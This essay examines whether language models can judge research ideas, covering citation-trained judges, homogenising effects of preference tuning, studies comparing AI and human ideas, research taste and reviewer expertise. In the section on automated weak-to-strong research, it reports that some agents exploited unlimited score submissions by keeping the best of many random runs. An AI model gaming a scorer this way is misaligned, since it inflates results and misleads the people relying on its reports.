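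The studies of experimental results answer the objection best, because an idea's performance on a benchmark doesn't depend on how famous its authors are. Training improved predictions in those studies too, so models can learn to predict more than popularity. Benchmark results are weak evidence of importance, though, since a method can win on a benchmark that nobody needs. The chemist could train a judge on laboratory records to predict which coating will last longest. But there is no comparable record for deciding whether longer-lasting coatings matter more than faster charging, and citations may be the best large-scale evidence available.

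## Why wide reading can produce generic ideas and verdicts

Wide reading teaches a model what most researchers would suggest, but not necessarily which unusual suggestion is worth following. If a thousand battery laboratories asked the same model for a project, many might get nearly the same answer. Each answer could be sensible, yet the field would explore much less than if the laboratories had pursued different projects. The three proposed causes of this similarity are training to predict typical text, tuning towards answers that raters find familiar, and merging the views of rival schools into one opinion.

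### Training to predict typical text

In the main phase of training, models learn to predict the next word. Suppose 60% of researchers who write about cracked coatings suggest a softer polymer, 30% a thinner layer and 10% a different electrode. A model that learned these proportions perfectly and sampled its answers in those proportions would be as varied as the researchers. Learning to predict makes a model generic only if the model always gives the most likely answer or learns common patterns better than rare ones.

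Models seem to learn some rare patterns badly, such as the null hypothesis, a prediction that two things are unrelated. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 models propose hypotheses for the puzzles behind recent preprints. Every model, even the research agents that could search the web, proposed null hypotheses less often than the scientists who wrote the preprints. Scientists rarely publish null hypotheses, and Bao and colleagues suggest that training weakens rare forms of reasoning still further. But all 26 models were finished products, so tuning after the initial training could also be responsible.

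Other evidence points to that later tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research by Liu in which fine-tuning on example answers preserved variety, while training on people's preferences reduced it. After preference training, a model's answers all meant the same thing for 40% to 79% of the questions in one test of truthfulness. Users often want consistent answers to factual questions, so these figures are weaker evidence about research ideas. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on examples can be less or more varied than the text they imitate.

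A habit that looks like the average of everything a model has read can come from a small set of examples seen late in training. In *Character-Name Concentration*, Hamilton and Mimno trace one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data for its final stages of training.

### Tuning towards familiar answers

After the main phase of training, developers usually show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that raters tended to choose the answer to which an untuned model would assign a higher probability, even when both answers were equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias. Collecting more ratings does not remove it,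 because the ratings accurately record what people like.

A modest bias toward familiar answers among raters can have a large effect. In the standard theory of this training, the tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to p × exp(r/β), where p is the answer's probability before tuning, r is a reward that represents the raters' approval, and β controls how closely the model keeps to its earlier behaviour. Suppose raters think the three remedies for cracking are equally good, but give a familiarity bonus of α log p. The tuned probability is then proportional to p^(1 + α/β).

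| Remedy | Before tuning | After tuning, α = β | After tuning, α = 3β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softer polymer | 60% | 78% | 94% |
| Thinner layer | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Different electrode | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |

With the stronger bias, a remedy that one researcher in ten would suggest almost disappears from the model's answers. The model may still be able to discuss it well if the chemist asks.

Tuning may not explain generic verdicts. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that tuning made models' writing more predictable but barely changed how much they favoured predictable writing as judges. It also cites evidence that model judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. That preference may therefore come mostly from the main training phase, and could be one reason model judges judged research questions written by GPT-5.5 more favourably than experts did. A developer who restored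 variety to a model's ideas might still have a judge that discards the unusual ones.

### Merging rival schools into one opinion

Suppose battery research has four schools, each with its own bold project. Each school gives its own project 10 points and the other three bold projects 2 points each. All four schools give a fifth, safe project 6 points.

| Project | School A | School B | School C | School D | Average |
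|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's bold project | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B's bold project | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C's bold project | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| D's bold project | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Safe project | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The safe project wins even though no school ranks it first. It also wins every pairwise comparison, because three of the four schools prefer it to any particular bold project.

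Merging opinions does the most harm when many people rely on the result, but for a single decision the average may be right. Suppose one school's scores are the true values, but nobody knows which school's. A chemist who can fund only one project should expect 4 points from a bold project and 6 from the safe one. But if four laboratories all choose the safe project, they learn 6 points' worth between them. If each did a different bold project, they would learn 10 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 16 points' worth.

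There seems to be no direct test of whether models merge schools of thought like this, but researchers disagree enough for such merging to matter. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven researchers in quantum algorithms choose between pairs of proposals, and some made opposite choices on the same pairs. On those pairs, a model that gives everyone the same ranking must get at least one researcher's choice wrong.

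Bao and colleagues offer two pieces of indirect evidence. When they asked three models to rate hypotheses from 1 to 9, the scores bunched in the upper middle of the scale, and encouraging the models to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points. Such scores could come from averaging rival opinions or from a tendency to be polite. Scientists rated the models' own hypotheses lowest in social science, where Bao and colleagues think competing theories left the models no consensus to imitate. But the scientists rated only AI hypotheses, so social scientists may be harsher raters.

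### How model ideas differ from human ones

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) examined what kinds of ideas models produce in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications* and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and had them propose research ideas. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted the human and AI ideas by research motivation and type of contribution.

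| Kind of idea | Human papers | The nine models |
|---|---|---|
| The reason is to connect separate literatures, methods or evidence | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| The contribution is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |

In a closer analysis of two of the models, "integrate" was the main operation in 34% of AI ideas and 2% of human ones. People were much more likely to replace one part of an existing method (9% of human ideas, against 1% of AI ideas).

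This result complicates the argument from breadth. A model that proposes connecting literatures half the time is probably following a template, even though wide reading should make it good at finding such connections. Still, the sorting model rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas slightly more specific and less formulaic than the human ones, though Claude's ideas fell into a narrower range of types.

The experiment probably exaggerates the difference. Each model was given a handful of papers and instructed to look for gaps across them, which makes an idea that combines them more likely. The human researchers had no such list, because Chen and colleagues reconstructed it from the finished paper. Other wordings of the prompt produced the same preference, but the models were presumably still working from a list.

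In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) found a smaller difference across a wider range of science. They generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power, and gave the agents five starting papers each time. On a measure of distance between texts, AI ideas in the same area were on average 7.5% closer together than human papers. Only 10.5% of the AI ideas had a research question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method.

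A narrow range does not always mean poor ideas. GPT-5.4 had the narrowest range of the five models Tang and Yang tested, but the human papers most similar to its ideas had about as many citations as later human work in the same areas. For the other four models, the most similar papers had fewer. This measure is rough because similar papers' citation counts only weakly predict a paper's own (a correlation of about 0.16).

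### Matching what researchers did next

Zhong and colleagues tested whether models arrive at the ideas that researchers later pursue. They gave agents access to literature only up to the end of 2025, and the agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals in machine-learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models (systems that learn to predict how an environment will change). Each agent had up to 20 steps to search and redraft before it had to submit.

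The team compared the citations and ideas in the proposals with those in human papers from 2026. For citations, they matched each proposal with the human paper whose reference list overlapped most with its own, and matched each human paper with a proposal in the same way. For ideas, a model summarised every document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A judge then checked which headings of each human paper matched any of the five most similar proposals. Matches that are rare among human papers, such as a shared research plan, counted more.

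The baseline is how high the human papers score against one another. On average, the agents reached 26% of that baseline on citations and 18% on ideas, and no group of agents reached half of it on either. The baseline is hard to match because researchers publishing in August 2026 could read work from earlier that year, while the agents could not. Even so, the agents were closer to people in what they read than in what they proposed.

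An analysis of DeepSeek-V4-Flash suggests that a model can cover most of a field's tasks and methods and still miss many of the ways people combine them. In automated research, the human papers covered 200 kinds of task, while an equal number of DeepSeek proposals covered only 36 when the agents had no assigned topic. When each agent had a topic and could read other agents' earlier proposals, the proposals covered 192 kinds of task and used most of the methods that people used. But they covered only about half of the human pairings of task and method, weighted by how common each pairing was, and their score for matching ideas barely rose.

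One human paper, for example, aimed to reduce the time a language model spends loading parts of itself into fast memory. The researchers retrained the component that selects the parts so that it favours recently used ones. An AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and added software to predict which parts it would need next. Both approaches are reasonable, so a proposal isn't bad just because it differs from a human paper.

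### Whether different means overlooked

To find out whether the unmatched proposals were good directions that people had missed, Zhong and colleagues had 11 experienced reviewers rate 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. Half of the proposals had a matching human paper, and half of the papers had a matching AI proposal. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

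| Documents | Overall rating | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposals that matched a human paper | 39 | 54 |
| AI proposals that matched none | 38 | 47 |
| Human papers that matched an AI proposal | 50 | 69 |
| Human papers that matched none | 49 | 72 |

Unmatched AI proposals scored about as well overall as matched ones but lower on expected success, which suggests that people had not just overlooked them. Unmatched human papers scored almost as high as matched ones, so the reviewers were not just penalising unusual ideas.

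Two problems make the gap between AI and human work less certain. Reviewers labelled the AI proposals as AI-generated in 86% of reviews, and may have scored them lower for that reason. They also read the human papers' abstracts, which usually include results that make success easier to believe. Neither problem obviously explains the gap between matched and unmatched AI proposals, but that comparison includes only 48 proposals of each kind.

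Across the six models, matching human ideas was a poor guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most and received the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched among the fewest, yet reviewers rated its proposals slightly above the human papers for soundness and well above them for contribution. Zhong and colleagues say that their scores measure agreement with a community's choices, not scientific merit.

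### Scientists' own preference for the familiar

Experts' ratings can also reward conformity. Bao and colleagues invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that models had derived from their own papers. The models saw each paper's puzzle and background but not its hypotheses. Of those invited, 6,749 scientists rated the models' hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them.

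The scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, although they considered those less novel. This preference was partly reasonable, since they had just published evidence on something similar. But it remained after controlling for their ratings of each hypothesis's probability, feasibility and novelty. Probability also affected their willingness about two and a half times as much as novelty did. If models favour safe ideas, they may have learned this partly from people.

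Bao and colleagues then trained a model with 14 billion parameters on the ratings. Given two hypotheses, the biology version picked the one a scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. A research agent that could search the web but had no such training scored 43%, 55% and 41%. It did worse than guessing on novelty and feasibility, probably because it often gave both hypotheses the same score. For comparison, two conference reviewers agree about which of two submissions is better 61% of the time, though that is a different task.

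Like training on citations, this teaches a model a group's preferences, including the one for the familiar. But the trained model scores novelty, feasibility and probability separately, so a laboratory that wanted bolder ideas could give novelty more weight than the scientists did.

### Retrieval, reasoning and personas

Searching the literature takes agents' ideas further from their starting papers but does not clearly make them better. In Tang and Yang's study, the average distance between an idea and its five starting papers was 0.27 without search and between 0.31 and 0.38 with it. Later human papers averaged 0.41. But search did not help the agents anticipate the following year's most common topics: their ideas covered 33% of those topics without search and between 23% and 33% with it. When Chen and colleagues replaced the abstracts with summaries of full papers, the mix of ideas from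 the two models they tested moved slightly further from the human mix.

The evidence conflicts on whether reasoning widens or narrows the range of ideas a model produces. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, covered a wider range of hypotheses than ordinary chat models. Chen and colleagues compared the same model with extended reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning narrowed the range. With reasoning on, the share of ideas based on connecting literatures rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both findings could be right, because reasoning might lead a model to more varied subjects but also make it more likely to approach each one by connecting two literatures. Chen and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better, but it covers only two models, one of them very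 small.

Bao and colleagues gave model judges personas by showing them each scientist's own hypotheses and asking them to rate as that scientist would. The personas usually improved agreement with the scientist slightly, but not significantly for the judge that could search the literature. That judge became less accurate about novelty when the literature it found conflicted with the persona on what was new.

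### Larger and more varied populations

Giving every agent a different topic makes a group of proposals much more varied. For K2 Horizon, the newest model that Zhong and colleagues tested, the score for diversity of ideas in machine-learning systems rose from 49% to 83%, close to the human papers' 85%. But its score for matching human ideas rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%, compared with 13.6% for the human papers. Agents can evidently produce varied ideas more easily than the ideas that researchers choose.

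Zhong and colleagues also made some groups of agents 4 to 17 times larger so that they generated more proposals, but the matching scores rose only slowly and then levelled off. Tuning towards familiar answers would have this effect. If a model gives an approach a 1% probability, 300 independent proposals will include it at least once about 95% of the time. If tuning has cut the probability to 0.01%, 300 proposals will include it only 3% of the time, and 5,000 will include it 39% of the time.

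Changing how the model chooses its answers may be easier. Developers can make the choice more random, but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that this increases incoherence more than novelty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an alternative called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers with an estimated probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This could recover remedies that the model knows but rarely offers, such as the different electrode, but it would not show which were worth trying.

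### Training on one researcher's taste

If models merge rival schools, the most direct remedy is to train each model on one person's judgments. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had two PhD researchers each rate 2,000 AI-generated ideas, trained a separate judge on each person's ratings, and used each judge to train a small model to write ideas that person would like. One researcher preferred their personal model's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a much larger but older model, in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other did in 17 of 30. Random choices would match or beat the combined 36 of 60 about 8% of the time.

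Much of what the judges learned applied to both researchers. The judge trained on the first researcher's ratings put pairs of new ideas in that researcher's order 77% of the time, and the judge trained on the second researcher's ratings did so 75% of the time. For the second researcher's preferences, the figures were 80% and 75%. Judges trained on language models' ratings agreed with the two researchers only 46% to 67% of the time. Learning what people like seems to have mattered more than learning what one person likes, at least for these two.

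Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern with much less data. Their general model of researchers' preferences scored 68.0% on new pairs, with more weight given to the choices people were surest of. Adapting it to each person with 15 comparisons raised the score to 69.3%, a difference of about one choice across seven people with ten test pairs each. Fifteen comparisons may be too few to capture how someone differs from the field, even when the differences are large.

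Personal models could also make each researcher more predictable, because scientists already favour ideas like their own. In the example of the four schools, each school's model would recommend that school's own bold project. The field would gain from trying all four, but no school would learn from its model that a rival's project was better.

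## What researchers learn by doing research rather than reading about it

Gu, Fan and their colleagues found that a model can learn some of a researcher's taste from that researcher's choices. The researcher had to learn it by running projects and seeing how they turned out. If that experience teaches things that no text contains, a model that has only read about research will lack them.

### Nanda's account of taste

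Neel Nanda, who mentors new researchers, breaks research taste into four parts. Intuition is the quick sense that an experiment looks promising or that an odd result is worth investigating. An explicit framework is knowledge a researcher can reason with step by step, such as how a system works and what each technique can reveal about it. The strategic picture is knowledge of a field's open problems and what people have already tried. Conviction keeps a researcher going when results are messy, though Nanda warns that people usually become confident long before their intuitions are right.

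Nanda thinks frameworks and the strategic picture are far easier to learn from papers and conversations than intuition, which develops slowly through repeated attempts. Reading should therefore help less with ranking research directions than with checking novelty or finding past failures.

Nanda compares intuition to a neural network that starts out poor and improves with data. Feedback on an experiment's design often arrives within hours or days, so judgment about experiments develops much faster than judgment about which projects to choose.

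Researchers could learn little from successes and failures alone, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one method of choosing projects succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test, a researcher would have to finish nearly 400 projects with each method. People must be learning from much more than whether each project worked, and Nanda's advice is largely about how to do this, including by writing down predictions, working out afterwards why something failed, and guessing what a mentor will say before asking. Asking a mentor gives researchers feedback within minutes that draws on years of other results.

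Nanda tells people to guess a paper's methods and results before looking at them. Language models already do something similar in training, when they guess each next word of a paper. They can also learn to predict citations from existing records, without waiting for any paper to age. Slow feedback is therefore less of an obstacle for a model than for a person, provided that somebody has recorded the outcome. But Nanda also warns that many choices in papers were made for no good reason. A finished paper also rarely mentions the anomaly the researchers decided to ignore, or the week they nearly gave up.

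### Sourbut's argument

Oliver Sourbut argues that no amount of general knowledge lets a researcher skip experiments. The argument has five steps.

1. Progress in research depends on how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each one, and how well they choose them.
2. Choosing well requires taste, a learned sense of which experiments will be informative. Reasoning can improve a plan, but only with some sense of what a good plan looks like.
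3. Taste is specific to a domain. Evolution gave people curiosity and a love of play, but nobody is born knowing which experiments will reveal how a new material behaves.
4. Taste goes out of date. As the frontier moves, good intuitions stop working, and in a fast field such as AI this can happen quickly.
5. So even the world's best reasoner, with as much general knowledge as everyone else combined, would still have to experiment. Its reasoning would help it choose better experiments and get results sooner.

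There is a standard way to measure how informative an experiment is. If a test has two possible results, with probabilities p and 1 − p, its expected information in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A fair coin toss gives one bit, and a result that is easy to predict gives much less.

Suppose the battery chemist can test a coating at room temperature or at 60 degrees, and the literature suggests a 95% chance that it will hold at room temperature and a 50% chance at 60 degrees. The room-temperature test would give 0.29 bits of information and the hot test 1 bit, so a model that had read the literature would recommend the hot test. But the chemist knows that hot tests in the laboratory's old oven give the wrong answer about 30% of the time, a fault known only to people who have used it. With that error rate, the hot test gives only 0.12 bits, so the room-temperature test is more informative.

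The chemist could write down the fact about the oven for a model to read. Sourbut suggests passing on taste through lab notes and interviews with experts, and private logs of failed experiments could serve the same purpose. Some knowledge gained through practice is harder to write down. A chemist who has watched hundreds of voltage curves may recognise a badly sealed cell at a glance without being able to explain how. Sourbut thinks people usually learn more by trying research than by reading about it, because language conveys much less than direct experience.

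### How much the argument proves

Sourbut's conclusion about discovery is hard to dispute. If nobody knows how a coating behaves at 60 degrees, somebody has to heat it, or at least run a good simulation. But that doesn't mean a judge needs personal experience to choose well. The model could rule out two of the chemist's projects from reading alone because other people had already done the experiments. Sourbut accepts that different people or systems can propose, choose and carry out experiments, though the process will work better if these parts fit together closely.

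Taste is also only partly specific to a domain. Sourbut separates general principles of exploration, which transfer between fields, from the experience a researcher uses to judge what is interesting in a particular field. Consistent with this, the judges trained on citations and journal decisions carried only part of their skill over to new fields.

Reading is not enough for the best judgment at the frontier, where a decision may depend on facts that nobody has written down. It could still be enough for useful judgment, or even better judgment than a typical researcher's. Most researchers have never run an experiment on most of the questions they judge, so they rely on reading too.

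Sourbut concedes that models start with some research taste, because their training text is full of hints about which experiments are worth doing. This helps the case for AI judgment. Sourbut described the models' ideas about experiment design as sensible but sometimes basic, and models have since become much better at choosing experiments.

The other concession is that copies of a model can pool their experience, which could eventually give AI better taste than any person or laboratory. A thousand copies that each finished one project would together have enough results to tell the 60% method from the 50% one. But this advantage comes from carrying out the projects, not from breadth. If taste depends mainly on pooled experience, AI judgment should improve most after AI can run projects reliably, which is the opposite of what the argument from breadth implies.

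### How closeness to a field changes reviewers' scores

Funders often ask scientists to score proposals outside their own specialty. Comparing these reviewers with specialists partly tests how much experience in a field improves judgment.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment run inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. In it, 142 accomplished medical researchers scored 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring them. A librarian tagged the proposals with standard medical keywords, and the team compared these with the keywords on each researcher's own papers to measure how close each proposal was to that researcher's work.

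Reviewers whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it 0.9 to 1.1 points lower than the most distant reviewers did, depending on the statistical model. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more flaws. Rivalry is a less likely explanation, because reviewers showed no extra harshness toward the very closest proposals, and junior and senior reviewers responded to closeness in much the same way.

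Reviewers also gave low scores to the most novel fifth of proposals, those with the largest share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature, though a little novelty raised scores. Nobody can assign novelty at random, so the most novel proposals may really have been weaker. Distant reviewers showed no sign of penalising novelty less than close reviewers did, so being an outsider did not seem to make people more open to unusual ideas.

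When the team ranked the proposals using only scores from the specialists closest to each one, the average proposal moved 31.8 places from its position in the full group's ranking. The average difference between two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would be about 50 places, so the specialists agreed with the wider group only loosely. Some of the difference is noise, because fewer people contributed to the specialists' ranking. But after the team corrected for individual reviewers' habits, the specialists' ranking of the best proposals moved even further from the group's. The specialists may have been noticing subtle differences that an average of more distant opinions would miss. The team could not confirm this because it had no measure of which proposals were better.

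The economist Danielle Li used a measure of quality in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) and found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Li also found that the information did at least as much good as the bias did harm. An earlier version, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), describes the method and gives detailed figures for almost 100,000 applications.

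Li counted reviewers as close to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Better scientists attract more citations, so simply comparing applicants with more and fewer close reviewers would mix the effect of closeness with that of quality. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent committee members among those reviewers. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones but similar scientific records. Li measured the quality of both funded and rejected applications by counting citations to papers that the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, because the grant was very unlikely to have funded work that appeared so soon.

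Each additional permanent committee member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. Li attributes part of this to bias. But the link between quality and the committee's decision was also more than 50% stronger for applicants with at least one close permanent member. If the committee had treated these applicants as strangers, both effects would have disappeared and the quality of the funded research would have fallen by 2% to 3%.

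Reviewers judging work close to their own area were harsher at the medical school and more generous at the NIH. This may be because the NIH reviewers knew whose work they were judging and discussed it in committee.

Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, compared reviewers' scores with the projects' later results. They studied 5,769 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, and followed the funded projects for at least five years. They measured how close each proposal was to the reviewer's own work by comparing its text with the reviewer's papers. The table shows how much less a funded project produced when its reviewer had scored it one step worse on a five-step scale.

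| Reviewer's closeness to the proposal | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 11% fewer | 31% fewer |
| One standard deviation closer than average | 21% fewer | 52% fewer |
| In the closest quarter | 20% fewer | 63% fewer |
| In the other three quarters | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

The results for reviewers moderately close to the topic depend on the method of analysis. When Franzoni and colleagues assumed that predictive skill changes steadily with closeness, reviewers of average closeness had some skill. When they separated the closest quarter of reviewers from the rest, the rest had no detectable skill, but that group included people who knew almost nothing about the subject. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* were no better at predicting results, so general excellence did not replace knowledge of the topic.

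Specialists were usually right when they judged a project negatively, but they often overrated projects in their own area. The foundation did not assign reviewers at random, so specialists may have received proposals whose results were easier to predict. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, a trial registered for December 2025 and January 2026, uses random assignment to address this problem.

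### A judge with no field of its own

A language model resembles a reviewer who is moderately close to every field and has no career in any of them. Evidence from people suggests such a judge would be fairer than a specialist but less perceptive. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) quotes Li on how hard it is to get reviewers' information without their conflicts of interest. People usually acquire both by working in an area. A model can learn about battery coatings without a laboratory that needs funding, so it might provide some of the information without that bias. But it could miss the subtle differences between good proposals.

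Models know some fields much better than others. If they behave like the medical school's reviewers, they will score projects in obscure fields too generously, because they can see fewer of the problems there, and so rank those projects too high. This leniency would do little harm if a model knew every field equally poorly, because it would raise every score by about the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

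A more basic flaw in the comparison with people is that these studies measured closeness from reviewers' own publications, so the closest reviewers had probably both read more about a subject and done more work on it. A model has the specialist's reading without the practice. It could match specialists if their advantage comes mostly from reading, but if the advantage comes mostly from practice, it could do worse than even the distant reviewers at the medical school, who were all experienced researchers.

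The keyword measure is also a poor guide to how close a model is to a field, because it measures focus rather than knowledge. A specialist who has published ten papers on each of a proposal's 12 keywords, and nothing else, gets the maximum closeness of 1. If the specialist had also published ten papers on each of 1,200 other keywords, closeness would fall to √(12/1212), or about 0.1, even though the specialist would know just as much about the proposal. By this measure, a model that had read everything would seem distant from every field.

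Models are biased too, even though they have no career at stake. They tend to be lenient and seem to favour predictable writing. Human reviewers from different areas favour different work, so a mixed committee can cancel out some of their biases. But fifteen copies of one model would mostly have the same biases, and averaging their scores would not remove the shared ones. Averaging would not have helped the most novel proposals at the medical school either, because both close and distant reviewers marked them down.

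## Whether judgment or execution arrived first

If reading is enough for good research judgment, models should have become good judges of research while they were still poor at carrying it out. By late 2026 there was enough evidence to check this prediction. It holds narrowly for finding existing work. But models seem to have learned to choose experiments at about the same time as they learned to run them, or a little later, and choosing goals was still their weakest skill in mid-2026.

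The check is fair only if it uses similar standards for judgment and execution. If any useful piece of advice counts as judgment but only weeks of faultless work count as execution, judgment will always seem to come first.

### Old proofs and new ones

The dates are clearest in mathematics. ChatGPT was finding forgotten solutions to Erdős problems in October 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro proved Problem 728 on January 4, 2026. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* quotes Tao as saying that AI solved it "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback. Another AI tool, Aristotle, translated the proof into Lean and fixed minor errors.

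The argument from breadth predicts this order, but a gap of less than three months is weak support. Both dates depend on when somebody happened to try. Sawhney came across Problem 339 while browsing, and an earlier model might have found the same paper if anyone had asked. AI could also probably produce a new proof before the date of the first one, because a proof doesn't count as new if somebody later finds it in an old paper. This happened to the AI proof of Problem 333 at Christmas 2025. If the model worked out that proof for itself, the gap was even shorter.

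Success rates are better evidence than the dates of first successes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems, of which only 1% to 2% succeeded. Tao likewise estimated that AI tools could solve 1% to 2% of the open problems with minimal human help, and warned that many of the easier ones had never had serious attention. At the start of 2026, then, models rarely proved anything new but were starting to find existing solutions routinely.

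That lead did not last long. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* describes ChatGPT's later proof of a problem that mathematicians had actually worked on. Tao said they had all made "a slight wrong turn at move one". The disproof of the unit distance conjecture followed in May 2026, seven months after the first literature finds. In these cases, AI found old proofs before it wrote new ones. People chose all the problems, so there is little evidence yet about AI's ability to choose them.

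### How long a task models can finish

Execution is usually measured by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate had risen from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months, which is longer than the gap between the Erdős finds and the first proof.

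A 50% success rate is not reliable execution. If a model has a 12-hour horizon, meaning it finishes 12-hour tasks half the time, and is equally likely to fail in every hour of work, its chance of finishing a t-hour task is 0.5^(t/12). It would finish a 40-hour task about 10% of the time and would be 90% reliable only on tasks shorter than two hours. Real failures are not spread so evenly, but the date on which execution "arrived" still depends heavily on the reliability we require.

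Experience inside the companies also suggests that long tasks still needed supervision in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. There was still time for the contrary view to be right if it requires only that good judgment came before reliable execution of long projects.

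Models look much stronger at execution when somebody has fixed the goal and progress is easy to measure. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, but models clearly passed people on this task between those two dates.

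### Agents that chose their own experiments

An experiment from April 2026 combined execution with some judgment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked AI agents to find ways of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(trained student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher).

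If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and training on correct answers would bring the student to 80%, a student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is uneven, because the two researchers would have spent about 112 hours if they worked eight-hour days, and they were adapting known methods instead of looking for new ones.

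The agents' discoveries were also less useful than the 97% suggests. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this, for example by trying many random starting points and keeping whichever happened to score best. The best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, but another worked only on the mathematics. When the team tried one of the top methods on a much larger model with Anthropic's own training systems, the score rose by half a point, which could have been noise.

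People chose the problem and the scoring rule, and they gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model learn from its own answers, and their final score was lower.

In one variant the team tried during development, Claude wrote a large pool of specific research ideas before anyone ran an experiment. This worked much worse than giving agents a vague direction and letting them develop ideas as results came in. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, and an agent committed to one of them wasted computing power that it would otherwise have redirected after an early bad result. These runs were preliminary, but they suggest that the agents' judgment improved because they could run experiments, and that judging from reading alone was not a good substitute.

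Breadth did help in another of these comparisons. Agents did best when they had all the other agents' findings in their own files and could browse them, because keyword searches missed findings the agents would not have thought to look for.

The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore question whether this kind of research needs taste or just variety. Each training run took less than two hours and a computer scored the result, so trying many ideas could work better than choosing carefully among them. The battery chemist cannot work this way because the coatings take months to test.

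### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's test of mid-project decisions gives dates for a more tactical kind of judgment. It used the 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive turn. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, had the better idea 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did 64% of the time in April 2026. With a sample this size, chance can easily move a score by eight or nine points, so 51% is effectively a tie. The rise to 64% is probably real, since both models faced the same moments.

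Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models had the better idea only about 20% of the time. This result is reassuring because it shows that the Claude judge did not always prefer the model's suggestion. It also shows how much the 64% figure depends on the selection of weak moments. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of weak moments and 20% of strong ones, it would beat the researchers overall only if at least 68% of their decisions were weak.

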